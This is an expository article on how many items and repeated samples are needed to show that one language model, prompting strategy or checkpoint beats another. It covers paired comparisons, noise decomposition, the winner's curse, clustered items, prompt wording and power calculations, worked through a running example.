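# How many samples are needed to declare one reasoning strategy or model better

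## What is being compared and what "best" can mean

An evaluation of a language model is an experiment in which an evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades the answers and reports the share that are correct. Developers use these scores to choose between models, between ways of prompting one model, and between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The result is usually a ranked list, and people call the top entry the best.

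Chance affects that list in two ways. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The questions are also a small sample of those the evaluator could have used. Either can place a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Yet Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, described a "highest number is best" mentality, in which reports print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead exceeds the noise. Budgets are often small. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives the example of a team whose budget covers either 40 software tasks or 100 math problems, and notes that the same choice recurs in automated research pipelines for every checkpoint or agent variant they evaluate.

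The number of questions and answers a comparison needs depends on what "best" means, whether the claim extends beyond the questions in the test, and how small a lead the user cares about. An evaluator has to settle these before calculating a sample size.

### Candidates, items and samples

A comparison starts with a table of scores. Each row is one item (a question or task), and each column is one candidate (a model, checkpoint or prompting strategy). *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents public leaderboards in this form. Its snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software engineering tasks, has 500 rows and 173 columns, with one score in each cell.

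A sample is one randomly generated answer by a candidate to an item, which the evaluator grades right (1) or wrong (0). A careful evaluator collects several samples per cell, because a single score doesn't show how much a candidate's answers vary. M is the number of candidates, N is the number of items and K is the number of samples in each cell.

Each cell has a success probability, the chance that a single sample from that candidate on that item is correct, which can't be observed directly. If this probability is 0.7, four samples contain exactly three right answers about 41% of the time and four right answers about 24% of the time, so the share of right answers in one cell is a rough guide at best. A candidate's average accuracy is its success probability averaged over items. The observed accuracy, the share of all its samples that were right, estimates that average.

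Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. For a single right-or-wrong answer with success probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero when the candidate always succeeds or always fails. The standard error uses the variance to give a margin of error for an average. If the N item scores have variance s², the standard error of their mean is s/√N, and the observed mean falls within two standard errors of the true mean in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment.

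The N in that formula counts items, not answers. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns students against pseudoreplication. For example, a network simulation that tracks a million data packets in one run is one experimental unit observed a million times. Four answers to the same item are similarly linked because they share that item's difficulty. Miller therefore averages the K answers to each item first, then computes the standard error across the item averages.

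In an invented example, a team compares five prompting strategies for one model, such as requesting the answer outright or requesting step-by-step working first. The team has 200 items and draws four samples per item with each strategy, so M = 5, N = 200 and K = 4. That makes 800 answers per strategy and 4,000 in all.

| Strategy | Right answers out of 800 | Observed accuracy | Points behind A |
|---|---|---|---|
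| A | 512 | 0.640 | – |
| B | 500 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| C | 488 | 0.610 | 3.0 |
| D | 480 | 0.600 | 4.0 |
| E | 448 | 0.560 | 8.0 |

The example needs two more numbers, both of which a real team would have to estimate. The variance of a strategy's single answers to the same item averages 0.10. Across items, the true difference in success probability between any two strategies has a variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of about 0.17. So even if A's true lead over B averages a point or two, items on which A leads or trails by 15 points are common.

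Strategy A's item scores, each the mean of four answers, have a variance of about 0.155 because items differ in difficulty and A's answers to the same item vary. The standard error of A's 0.640 is therefore √(0.155/200), or about 0.028. Treating the 800 answers as 800 separate items would give 0.017 and make the score seem much more precise than it is. The 0.028 applies only to A's score. The difference between two strategies has a smaller standard error because all five answered the same items.

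### Four meanings of "best"

"Best" most often means the highest average accuracy. This meaning suits a user who will apply one candidate to everything and values every correct answer equally. "Best" can also mean the candidate with the higher success probability on most items, or the one most likely to win a single contest in which all the candidates answer one random item once. A user may also want the best candidate for each item instead of an overall winner.

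Different meanings of "best" can favor different candidates. Suppose X has a success probability of 0.72 on 80 of 100 items and 0.40 on the other 20, while Y has 0.70 on all of them. X is better on four items out of five, but Y has the higher average accuracy, 0.700 against 0.656. X's 2-point lead on 80 items adds 1.6 points to its average relative to Y's, while its 30-point deficit on the other 20 takes away 6. Y also wins a single contest more often. If each candidate makes one independent attempt at the same randomly chosen item, only Y is correct 24.1% of the time and only X is correct 19.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, both are right or both are wrong. A user who could tell the two kinds of item apart beforehand could send each item to the better candidate and reach an average accuracy of 0.716, higher than either candidate alone.

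Medical statisticians know this conflict well. Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, point out that measures based on the chance that an individual fares better favor the treatment that helps the largest share of patients, while a difference in averages also weighs how much each patient gains or loses. They also show that comparing different individuals can mislead. Suppose a treatment helps 60% of patients a little and seriously harms the other 40%, who would have been the healthiest without it. Although the treatment helps most patients, a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), because the treated patient wins only if both come from the 60%. Evaluators of language models can avoid this problem by having both candidates answer the same item.

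When two candidates answer the same items and each answer is graded right or wrong, the single contest and average accuracy always give the same ranking. Suppose the candidates answer an item correctly with probabilities p and q. The first is the only one right with probability p(1 − q) and the second with probability q(1 − p), and the difference is p − q. Averaged over items, the win rate minus the loss rate therefore equals the gap in average accuracy, as it does for X and Y (0.241 − 0.197 = 0.044).

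The agreement can fail once there is a third candidate. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three models and two prompts. In the table, a model's win rate is its chance of beating another model on a prompt, averaged over prompts and opponents. The last column, calculated from the same probabilities, gives its chance of winning outright when all three compete at once.

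| Model | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average accuracy | Average win rate | Chance of being the only one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.155 | 0.058 |
| m2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.157 | 0.072 |
| m3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.078 |

The most accurate model comes last on both counts of wins. It never fails on the second prompt, but its rivals rarely fail there either, so most comparisons on that prompt are ties, and avoiding a loss does not raise a win rate. The ranking by win rate also depends on how the models are sampled. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had the three models draw on the same random numbers, m1 moved from last place to first, although every success probability, and therefore average accuracy, stayed the same.

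When scores are amounts, and not just right or wrong, the candidate with the highest average can differ from the one most likely to score highest, even with only two candidates. An inventory policy that earns 11 six times in ten and nothing otherwise will usually beat one that always earns 10, though it averages only 6.6. *Statistical Selection of the Best System* (Goldsman, Kim and Nelson, 2005), a tutorial on choosing among simulated designs, treats finding the policy with the highest expected profit and finding the one most likely to produce the largest actual profit as separate problems with separate procedures.

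The best candidate can be chosen for each item or at broader levels. *More Treatments More Problems* (2026) describes a data challenge in causal inference in which entrants named the most effective of several treatments for each individual's characteristics, for each subgroup, for the sample at hand and for the whole population, as separate tasks. An item-by-item answer is useful only to someone who can recognize the kind of item before choosing a candidate. With four samples per cell, it is also much harder to get right than an average over 200 items.

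Krishnamachari advises picking one primary metric before running an experiment and keeping to it. Evaluators should also define "best" beforehand, since someone who looks at the data first can often find a definition under which a favorite wins. Average accuracy seems a sensible default because a candidate's average does not change when other candidates are added or removed, and does not depend on how the candidates' random numbers are correlated.

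### These items, or items like them

A score of 0.640 on 200 items can support a claim about those items or about the population they represent. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's statisticians tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found wider margins of error for generalized accuracy, because those margins have to allow for the selection of the questions. On one benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model outperforms another could be true for the test questions but unproven for similar questions.

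Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example that separates being better on a particular set of questions from being better on new ones. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But if each model has an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, the number of right answers on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is not unusual, and another 100 questions might well have reversed it.

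In exceptional cases, only the exact items matter. Wang mentions a driving theory test whose questions are public, and famous open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) estimates accuracy on a fixed question bank, so it needs no model of how the questions arose. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, observes that people almost never care about the particular items and report a score because they expect it to generalize. Miller formalizes this expectation by treating the questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population", with a correction for questions that come in related groups.

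The choice between a claim about these items and a claim about the population affects what more data can do. In the running example, the team could draw 100 samples per cell instead of four and learn with near certainty which strategy is best on its 200 items. But only more items would help it learn how the strategies would rank on another 200. A user who plans to run the winning strategy on next month's questions needs the claim about the population. That user should also be sure that the 200 items resemble next month's questions, which no formula can check.

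### The smallest difference that matters

No finite test can reliably find the best of several candidates if the true gap between the top two can be arbitrarily small. The solution, which Goldsman and colleagues trace to the statistician Robert Bechhofer in 1954, is for the user to choose a gap too small to care about, called the indifference parameter, δ. If two candidates' average accuracies are within δ of each other, either is acceptable to the user. For the 25 inventory policies in the tutorial, δ is $10,000 of expected profit.

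For a language model, δ can come from a similar calculation. Suppose one strategy costs an extra 0.2 cents per item because it writes longer answers, and a right answer is worth 10 cents more than a wrong one. An extra 2 points of accuracy earn 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 cents per item, so the more expensive strategy breaks even at a lead of 2 points. A one-off changeover cost of $500, spread over 500,000 items, adds 0.1 cents per item and raises the break-even lead to 3 points. This margin applies in only one direction, because below it the user prefers the cheaper option, or the one already in place, rather than being indifferent. If the candidates cost the same and none is in use yet, δ is the loss of accuracy that the user would consider negligible.

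Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) take the same view of medical trials. In *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, they say that a trial's target difference should matter to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or those who pay for treatment. They list economic evaluation as one way to find that difference, and they advise against using the spread of the data to decide what is important. Researchers face a strong temptation to set the target too high, because halving it quadruples the sample needed in a standard two-arm trial.

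Recent AI evaluations have followed this advice unevenly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) states the rule that the analyst should set the margin from the smallest difference of practical interest before seeing data. However, it preregistered a margin of 2 points because that was the smallest margin the comparison could show with 2,000 items and accuracies near 0.95. That margin reflects the limits of the test, and a user for whom half a point is worth a lot of money would learn little from it. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a margin of 3 points, about 16 of its 542 tasks, and acknowledges that it was "chosen after seeing the data". Its main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a useful check but a narrow range. A reader whose own δ is 2 points cannot rely on those verdicts.

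A δ chosen for a good practical reason may still be too small for the data to test. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) examined companies that serve the same openly available models at different prices, to see whether a customer could take the cheapest without losing quality. With a margin of 5 points between the cheapest provider and the best one, the test established equivalence in only 4 of 17 cases. With about 150 observations and accuracy near 80%, the sampling uncertainty was at least as large as the margin, so the other 13 cases show neither that the providers differ nor that they are interchangeable. It is better to collect more data or leave the question open than to widen δ until the test passes, because a wider δ no longer tests the difference that matters to the customer.

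### The winner's curse

The top-scoring candidate's score tends to be too high, even when nobody has made a mistake or cheated. This is called the winner's curse. Every observed score is the true accuracy plus some good or bad luck, so picking the highest score favors lucky candidates as well as good ones. Xu and colleagues note that the effect persists on private benchmarks, where nobody can tune a model to the questions, because it comes from sampling noise alone.

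Choosing the candidate with the highest score can overstate its accuracy, even when each candidate's score is right on average. Suppose two candidates both have a true accuracy of 0.60, and each independently scores 0.63 or 0.57 with equal probability. At least one scores 0.63 in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the higher score averages 0.615. The evaluator therefore overstates the winner's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the winner is no better than the loser. With five such candidates, all five score 0.57 only once in 32 times, and the top score averages about 0.628.

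The curse is worst where many candidates of nearly equal ability compete, as they usually do at the top of a leaderboard. In the running example, Strategy A has the highest of five noisy scores, so its true accuracy is probably somewhat below 0.640.

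## Measuring the noise and dividing the budget between items and repeated samples

An evaluation can give a different score each time it runs on the same items, because a candidate may answer the same item differently each time. This variation is called prediction noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve coding set-ups ten times each on the same 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up combined a language model, a scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands) and a temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words). The gap between a set-up's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

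Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, varied the questions instead. They made three small open models always pick the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness in the answers, and ranked 20 prompts per model on five random subsets of a benchmark. With 200 questions in each subset, three to five different prompts came first across the five subsets, depending on the model and the benchmark. This variation is data noise, the change in scores that comes from testing on a different set of items.

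Adding items reduces both kinds of noise, while adding samples per item reduces only prediction noise but is often cheaper. A team therefore has to know how large each kind of noise is before it can divide its budget.

### The variance of a paired difference

When two candidates answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item. Suppose A and B answer an item correctly with probabilities p and q. The evaluator estimates the true difference, p − q, by sampling K answers from each candidate and subtracting B's share of correct answers from A's. One answer from A has variance p(1 − p), so the mean of K independent answers has variance p(1 − p)/K. B's mean has variance q(1 − q)/K. The two candidates' random errors are independent, so the estimated difference has variance [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/K.

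The true difference also varies from item to item. The law of total variance states that the variance of an observed item difference equals the variance of the true differences plus the average noise around them. The observed gap in average accuracy is the mean of N such differences, which gives

variance of the gap = [D + (P_A + P_B)/K] / N

Here D is the data variance, which is the variance of p − q across items. P_A and P_B are the prediction variances, which are the averages of p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). The square root of the whole expression is the standard error of the gap. Miller applied this decomposition to language model evaluations, and Wang later measured its parts for pairs of models.

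In the running example, D is 0.03 and each prediction variance is 0.10. With 200 items, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Samples per cell (K) | Variance of one observed item difference | Standard error of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.230 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.0425 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 0.030 | 1.2 |

The team drew four samples per cell, so Strategy A's 1.5-point lead over B is less than one standard error, while its 8-point lead over E is four standard errors. Even with unlimited samples per cell, the standard error would be 1.2 points, because the 200 items might happen to suit one strategy. A team that cares only about these 200 items can drop D from the formula. The standard error is then 1.6 points at K = 4 and shrinks toward zero as K grows.

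Most of the precision here comes from pairing A and B on the same items. Items that are hard for one strategy are usually hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other on each item removes that shared difficulty. If A and B had answered separate sets of 200 items, the standard error of their gap would have been 3.9 points instead of 2.0, and the team would have needed almost four times as many items to bring it back down to 2.0.

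### Estimating the two parts

An evaluator can compute the standard error as s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N observed item differences, without separating the variance between items from the sampling noise within them. This works even with one sample per item from each model or strategy. The separate variances matter for planning because they determine how much another sample per item would help. Estimating them takes at least two samples per item from each model or strategy.

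Prediction variance can be estimated from the disagreement among a candidate's answers to the same item. If a share r of the K answers is right, r(1 − r) underestimates p(1 − p) on average by a factor of (K − 1)/K, because r is computed from those same K answers. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects this. With four samples, an item contributes 0.33 if two answers are right, 0.25 if one or three are right, and zero if none or all are right. The average of these values over items is the estimate of P_A or P_B.

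The estimate of the data variance D needs a correction too. The variance of the observed item differences includes both the variance of the true differences and the prediction noise that remains after K samples, so the evaluator subtracts (P_A + P_B)/K from it. In the running example, that gives 0.08 − 0.20/4 = 0.03. Someone who skipped the subtraction would take D to be 0.08 and wrongly conclude that further samples were useless because the standard error could never fall below 2.0 points.

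Adding items doesn't remove this bias, because every item contributes the same excess on average. Wang checked the estimates on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, using five samples per problem and treating the values from 1,000 samples per problem as the truth. Without the correction, the estimated data variance was off by about 70%, even when Wang resampled the problems to imitate a test of 2,000 problems.

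A common shortcut for estimating prediction noise is to repeat the whole evaluation a few times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores, but this wastes most of the information. In Wang's simulation of 100 coin-flip items with five samples each, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the item-by-item estimate. The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report from ten runs are therefore rough but plausible. A typical value of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a prediction variance of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, close to the 0.10 in the running example.

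### More items or more samples

Suppose the team can draw 800 samples per strategy and has an unlimited supply of items. One sample on each of 800 items gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Four samples on each of 200 items give 2.0, and sixteen on each of 50 give 2.9. With a fixed number of samples B = NK, the variance is (K × D + P_A + P_B)/B, which rises with K. If new items cost nothing, one sample per item is always the most precise choice.

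*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested this kind of trade-off. It compared having a model plan all its web searches for a question in advance with having it plan each search after reading the earlier results. Three designs used nearly the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per search attempt | Standard error, in points |
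|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The points here measure word overlap with a reference answer. Asking more questions cut the standard error by 33% compared with drawing five answers from each search, and by 12.6% compared with making a third search attempt. But new questions require new searches, while repeated answers reuse text that the provider may charge less to process again. After counting those fees, Ning and colleagues could not determine whether more questions or more answers gave better value for money.

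Items also cost money when someone has to write them, check them or build a software environment for them. Let c be the cost of one new item, measured in samples. With M candidates and K samples per cell, each item costs c + MK in total, so a budget T buys T/(c + MK) items. The variance of a gap is then

[D + (P_A + P_B)/K] × (c + MK) / T

When this is multiplied out, one term, D × M × K, grows with K, and another, (P_A + P_B) × c/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of samples:

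K* = √[ (P_A + P_B)/D × c/M ]

For the five strategies this is √(1.33c), so four samples per cell are best if a new item costs as much as 12 samples. Suppose a sample costs 10 cents and an item $1.20. The example's design then costs $640 and has a standard error of 2.0 points. The same money would buy about 376 items with one sample per cell or about 70 with sixteen, and either design would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Two or eight samples per cell would give 2.1 points, so a rough value of K* is good enough.

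Repeats also make sense when a team has already used every task in a benchmark, say all 500. Taking more samples per task is then its only way to reduce noise on that benchmark.

### How large the two parts are in practice

Wang measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. When two models have similar accuracy p and each answers every item once, the variance of the difference between their scores on an item is usually close to p(1 − p). For two models near 70% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the gap is therefore about √(0.21/500), or 2.0 percentage points. A reader can calculate this from a published leaderboard without item-level results.

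Wang explains why the difference between two scores is no noisier than one score with a model in which most items are either easy or hard for both candidates. Success probabilities in this model follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, so half of the variance of a single answer comes from item difficulty and half from prediction noise. Pairing cancels the variance from item difficulty, and the prediction noise counts twice because there are two candidates, so the total is again p(1 − p). In the running example, the total is 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23, which matches 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 0.23.

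The rule is less accurate on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because two models' errors are closer to independent there and the noise is larger. All of Wang's data come from tests that grade answers for correctness, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of score.

Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. This makes averaging over repeated samples much more useful than it would be if item differences dominated. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models near 50% accuracy:

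| Analysis | Standard error of the gap, in points | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many samples | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one sample | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many samples | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the error by about a third, while using both shrinks it to between a third and a sixth of its original size. Averaging over repeated samples reduces prediction noise, but the variation from item difficulty remains without pairing, however many samples the evaluator draws.

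Averaging measures how often a single answer is right, but people may use the model by drawing many answers per item. If one strategy is right 60% of the time on every item and another 90%, a majority vote over many answers will get nearly every item right with either. A user who can reliably check answers, for example with a proof checker, might even prefer a strategy that succeeds 10% of the time on every item to one that always solves half the items and never solves the rest. Such users should count the whole vote, or the whole checked search, as one sample.

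### A ceiling on what repeats can gain

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Wang. The study ran 16 models on 99 recent coding problems from LeetCode, five times per problem under each of two prompts. It found that unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of a model's score by a factor of 1 + P/D, where P is that model's prediction variance and D is now the variance of its own success probability across items.

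The ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. Reruns help so little because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The intraclass correlation, the share of a single answer's variance that comes from differences between items, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

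These figures are for one model's score, and the ceiling can be much higher for the gap between two models. In the running example, the ceiling is 1 + 0.10/0.13, or about 1.8, for Strategy A's own score and 1 + 0.20/0.03, or about 7.7, for its gap over B. Pairing removes most of the data variance but none of the prediction variance, so repetition can remove a larger share of what remains. The same should hold for Zhou and colleagues' models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had ceilings of 1.29 and 1.20 for their separate scores. If their success probabilities had a correlation of 0.9 across problems, the ceiling for the gap between them would be about 3.4.

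The choice of K therefore depends on the goal. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs per problem are best for scoring one model only if adding a problem takes as many resources as generating about 88 answers. They use the formula for K* above with a single candidate, but their ratio of prediction to data variance was only about 0.28, compared with 6.7 for a paired gap in the running example. They also used a temperature of 0.3, below the usual range for studies of repeated sampling, and a higher temperature would probably raise their ceilings.

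Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to find out which case applies, but it gives only a rough answer. With two runs, their estimates of the ceiling were off by about 0.26 on average, when the typical ceiling was only 0.34 above its minimum of 1. Ning and colleagues, using 48 questions, got an even less stable estimate. When they went from two search attempts per question to five, the estimated share of variance due to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%. A small pilot can show whether repeats are worthwhile, but it is too imprecise to set an exact K.

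### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Miller warns that setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, can turn prediction noise into data noise. For example, if a model's success probabilities on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, zero temperature changes every probability above one half to 1 and every probability below it to 0. The answer to each question no longer varies between samples, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it.

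In two experiments, lowering the temperature barely changed the total noise. When Ning and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the answering step, repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time instead of 14.3%, but the standard error of their comparison was almost the same (2.38 points against 2.36). Wang found the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on a code-reasoning benchmark, because the lower temperature had less prediction noise but more data noise.

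Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make agents repeatable, because small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a word and lead the agent to take different steps. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, none of the six pairings of model and scaffold varied less from run to run at zero temperature. The setting also lowered one coding model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so evaluators should use the temperature at which they intend to run the model.

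### Noise between checkpoints

Developers often evaluate a model at regular intervals during training and plot the scores as a curve. If one training run's curve stays above another's, they conclude the first run is better. Wang points out that the fluctuation in such a curve shows only prediction noise, because every checkpoint answers the same items. Even if two curves are well separated, their order might reverse on a new set of items.

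Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using one answer per task on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis gave a z-score (the gap between the runs divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5.

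This is about what the variance formula predicts. The data part of the standard error was roughly a sixth of the prediction part, because the same tasks are hard for two models with the same ancestor. Averaging five results should then multiply the z-score by about 2.1, to 3.6. The extra precision required no new evaluations, since the developers had already evaluated those checkpoints. But the averaged result compares two stretches of training, so a developer who has to choose one checkpoint to release still needs several samples from that checkpoint.

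Comparing training methods adds another source of noise, because retraining a model with a different random seed can make it better or worse on many items at once. Wang compared runs that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, and on another, fewer did. In the first case, testing on more items would only confirm that the two models differ. To attribute a difference to the training method, a researcher has to train several models with each method.

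### Items that share a source

The variance formula divides by N on the assumption that items are independent. Many benchmarks violate this assumption because they contain several questions about one passage or many problems generated from one template. If each passage or template supplies m items whose results have correlation ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect.

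*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many problems from each school math template. The test always had 100 problems, and a small math model attempted each one 16 times.

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.88 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.24 |

The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the design effect with ten problems per template is 7.7. This means 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The measured increase was larger than the design effect implies, mainly because the 100-template test used up much of the limited pool, which made its score unusually steady. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates didn't widen at all, and with ten templates, 95% intervals contained the true score only 51%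 of the time.

Other sources matter less. Tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified had a correlation of only about 0.04, though 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark but raised it by only 10% on another.

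These results are all for single scores. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between item differences within a template, which reflects whether a template that favors A on one problem also favors A on the next. Suppose the 200 items in the running example came from 50 templates with four problems each, and the true differences within a template had a correlation of 0.5. The design effect would multiply D by 2.5 but not change prediction noise, so the standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.5 points. To account for this without estimating any correlation, the evaluator can average the differences within each template and calculate the standard error across the 50 averages. When there are few templates, adding more helps far more than adding problems from existing templates. On GSM-Symbolic, going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only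 about 2%.

### Prompt wording

Each strategy in the running example is given to the model in one particular wording, and another wording might score differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on common benchmarks after changing the questions in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding typos or extra spaces and paraphrasing. A single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were right. Each model answered each version only once, so that share includes some ordinary prediction noise and is an upper limit.

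Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Four wordings of the instructions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. The two results differ partly because Messing allowed only wordings that kept the task and answer format the same, with no typos, and measured their effect on an average over many items, where gains on some items offset losses on others.

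Wording can shift a candidate's accuracy across all items, and neither more items nor more samples will reduce that shift. If an evaluator tries V wordings of each strategy, and the shift in a strategy's average accuracy has variance W across wordings, the variance of the gap between two strategies increases by 2W/V. If the shift has a standard deviation of 1 point and each strategy has one wording, the standard error in the running example rises from 2.0 to 2.4 points, and it would not fall below 1.4 points even with unlimited items.

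A team that will deploy exactly these five prompts can leave this term out of the calculation, but a team that wants to claim that step-by-step reasoning beats direct answers has to include it, because the team has tested only one way of asking for each. The wording of the items can matter as well. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, observe that each benchmark question usually has a single hand-written phrasing and that the same people often write all of them, so the whole test may share a style that suits one model. They suggest testing several rewordings of each question and treating those rewordings as a group when calculating the margin of error, as an evaluator does with repeated samples.

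The team in the example could replace its four samples of one prompt with one sample from each of four wordings of the same strategy. It would still collect 800 answers per strategy, but the standard error for the broader claim would fall from 2.4 to 2.1 points. Messing's experiment on MMLU supports this change. With the same number of model calls, a plan that asked each item three times in the same words had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the calls for new items first, then for new wordings once the items ran out.

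## Sizing a comparison between two candidates

A team comparing two candidates can announce a winner when the candidates are equally good (a false positive), or it can miss a real difference. The team controls false positives by deciding how large a lead must be before it announces a winner. The numbers of items and samples then determine how often it will detect a real difference.

### False positives and power

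If strategies A and B in the running example had the same average accuracy, their observed scores would still differ by chance. With 200 items and four samples per cell, the standard error of the gap is 2.0 points, so the gap would exceed 3.9 points (1.96 standard errors) in either direction in 5% of experiments. A team that declares a winner only when the gap exceeds this threshold accepts a false-positive rate, or significance level α, of 5%. Papers often report the same test as a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the candidates were equal. A gap beyond the threshold has a p-value below 0.05.

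Power is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a given size. If A's true lead were 5 points, the observed lead would exceed 3.9 points about 71% of the time. If the true lead were 2 points, the observed lead would exceed 3.9 points only 17% of the time, and when it did, it would be more than 1.95 times the true lead. When power is low, most real differences therefore go undetected, and those that are detected tend to look larger than they are.

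### From a target gap to a number of items

A common target is 80% power. To reach it, the true gap δ has to be far enough above the threshold that the observed gap falls short only 20% of the time. On a normal curve, 20% of results lie more than 0.84 standard errors below the center, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If V is the variance of one observed item difference, the standard error is √(V/N). Solving δ = 2.80 × √(V/N) for N gives the number of items the team needs:

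N* = (z_α + z_power)² × V / δ²

Here z_α is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z_power is 0.84 for 80% power, so the squared sum is about 7.85. Solving for δ instead gives the smallest difference that a test with N items can detect with the same power:

smallest detectable difference = (z_α + z_power) × √(V/N)

In the running example, V falls from 0.23 with one sample per cell to 0.03 with unlimited samples, which gives these results:

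| Samples per cell (K) | Items needed for a 5-point gap | Items needed for a 2-point gap | Smallest detectable difference with 200 items, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 723 | 4,514 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 252 | 1,570 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 134 | 834 | 4.1 |
| No limit | 95 | 589 | 3.4 |

The team has 200 items with four samples each, but it would need 252 items to detect a 5-point gap. Detecting a 2-point gap takes 6.25 times as many items, because N* is inversely proportional to the square of δ. In this example, a team with a 500-item benchmark cannot reach 80% power for a 2-point gap, however many samples it draws per item. One sample per item again uses the fewest answers. Detecting the 5-point gap takes 723 answers per strategy at K = 1, 1,008 at K = 4 and 2,144 at K = 16.

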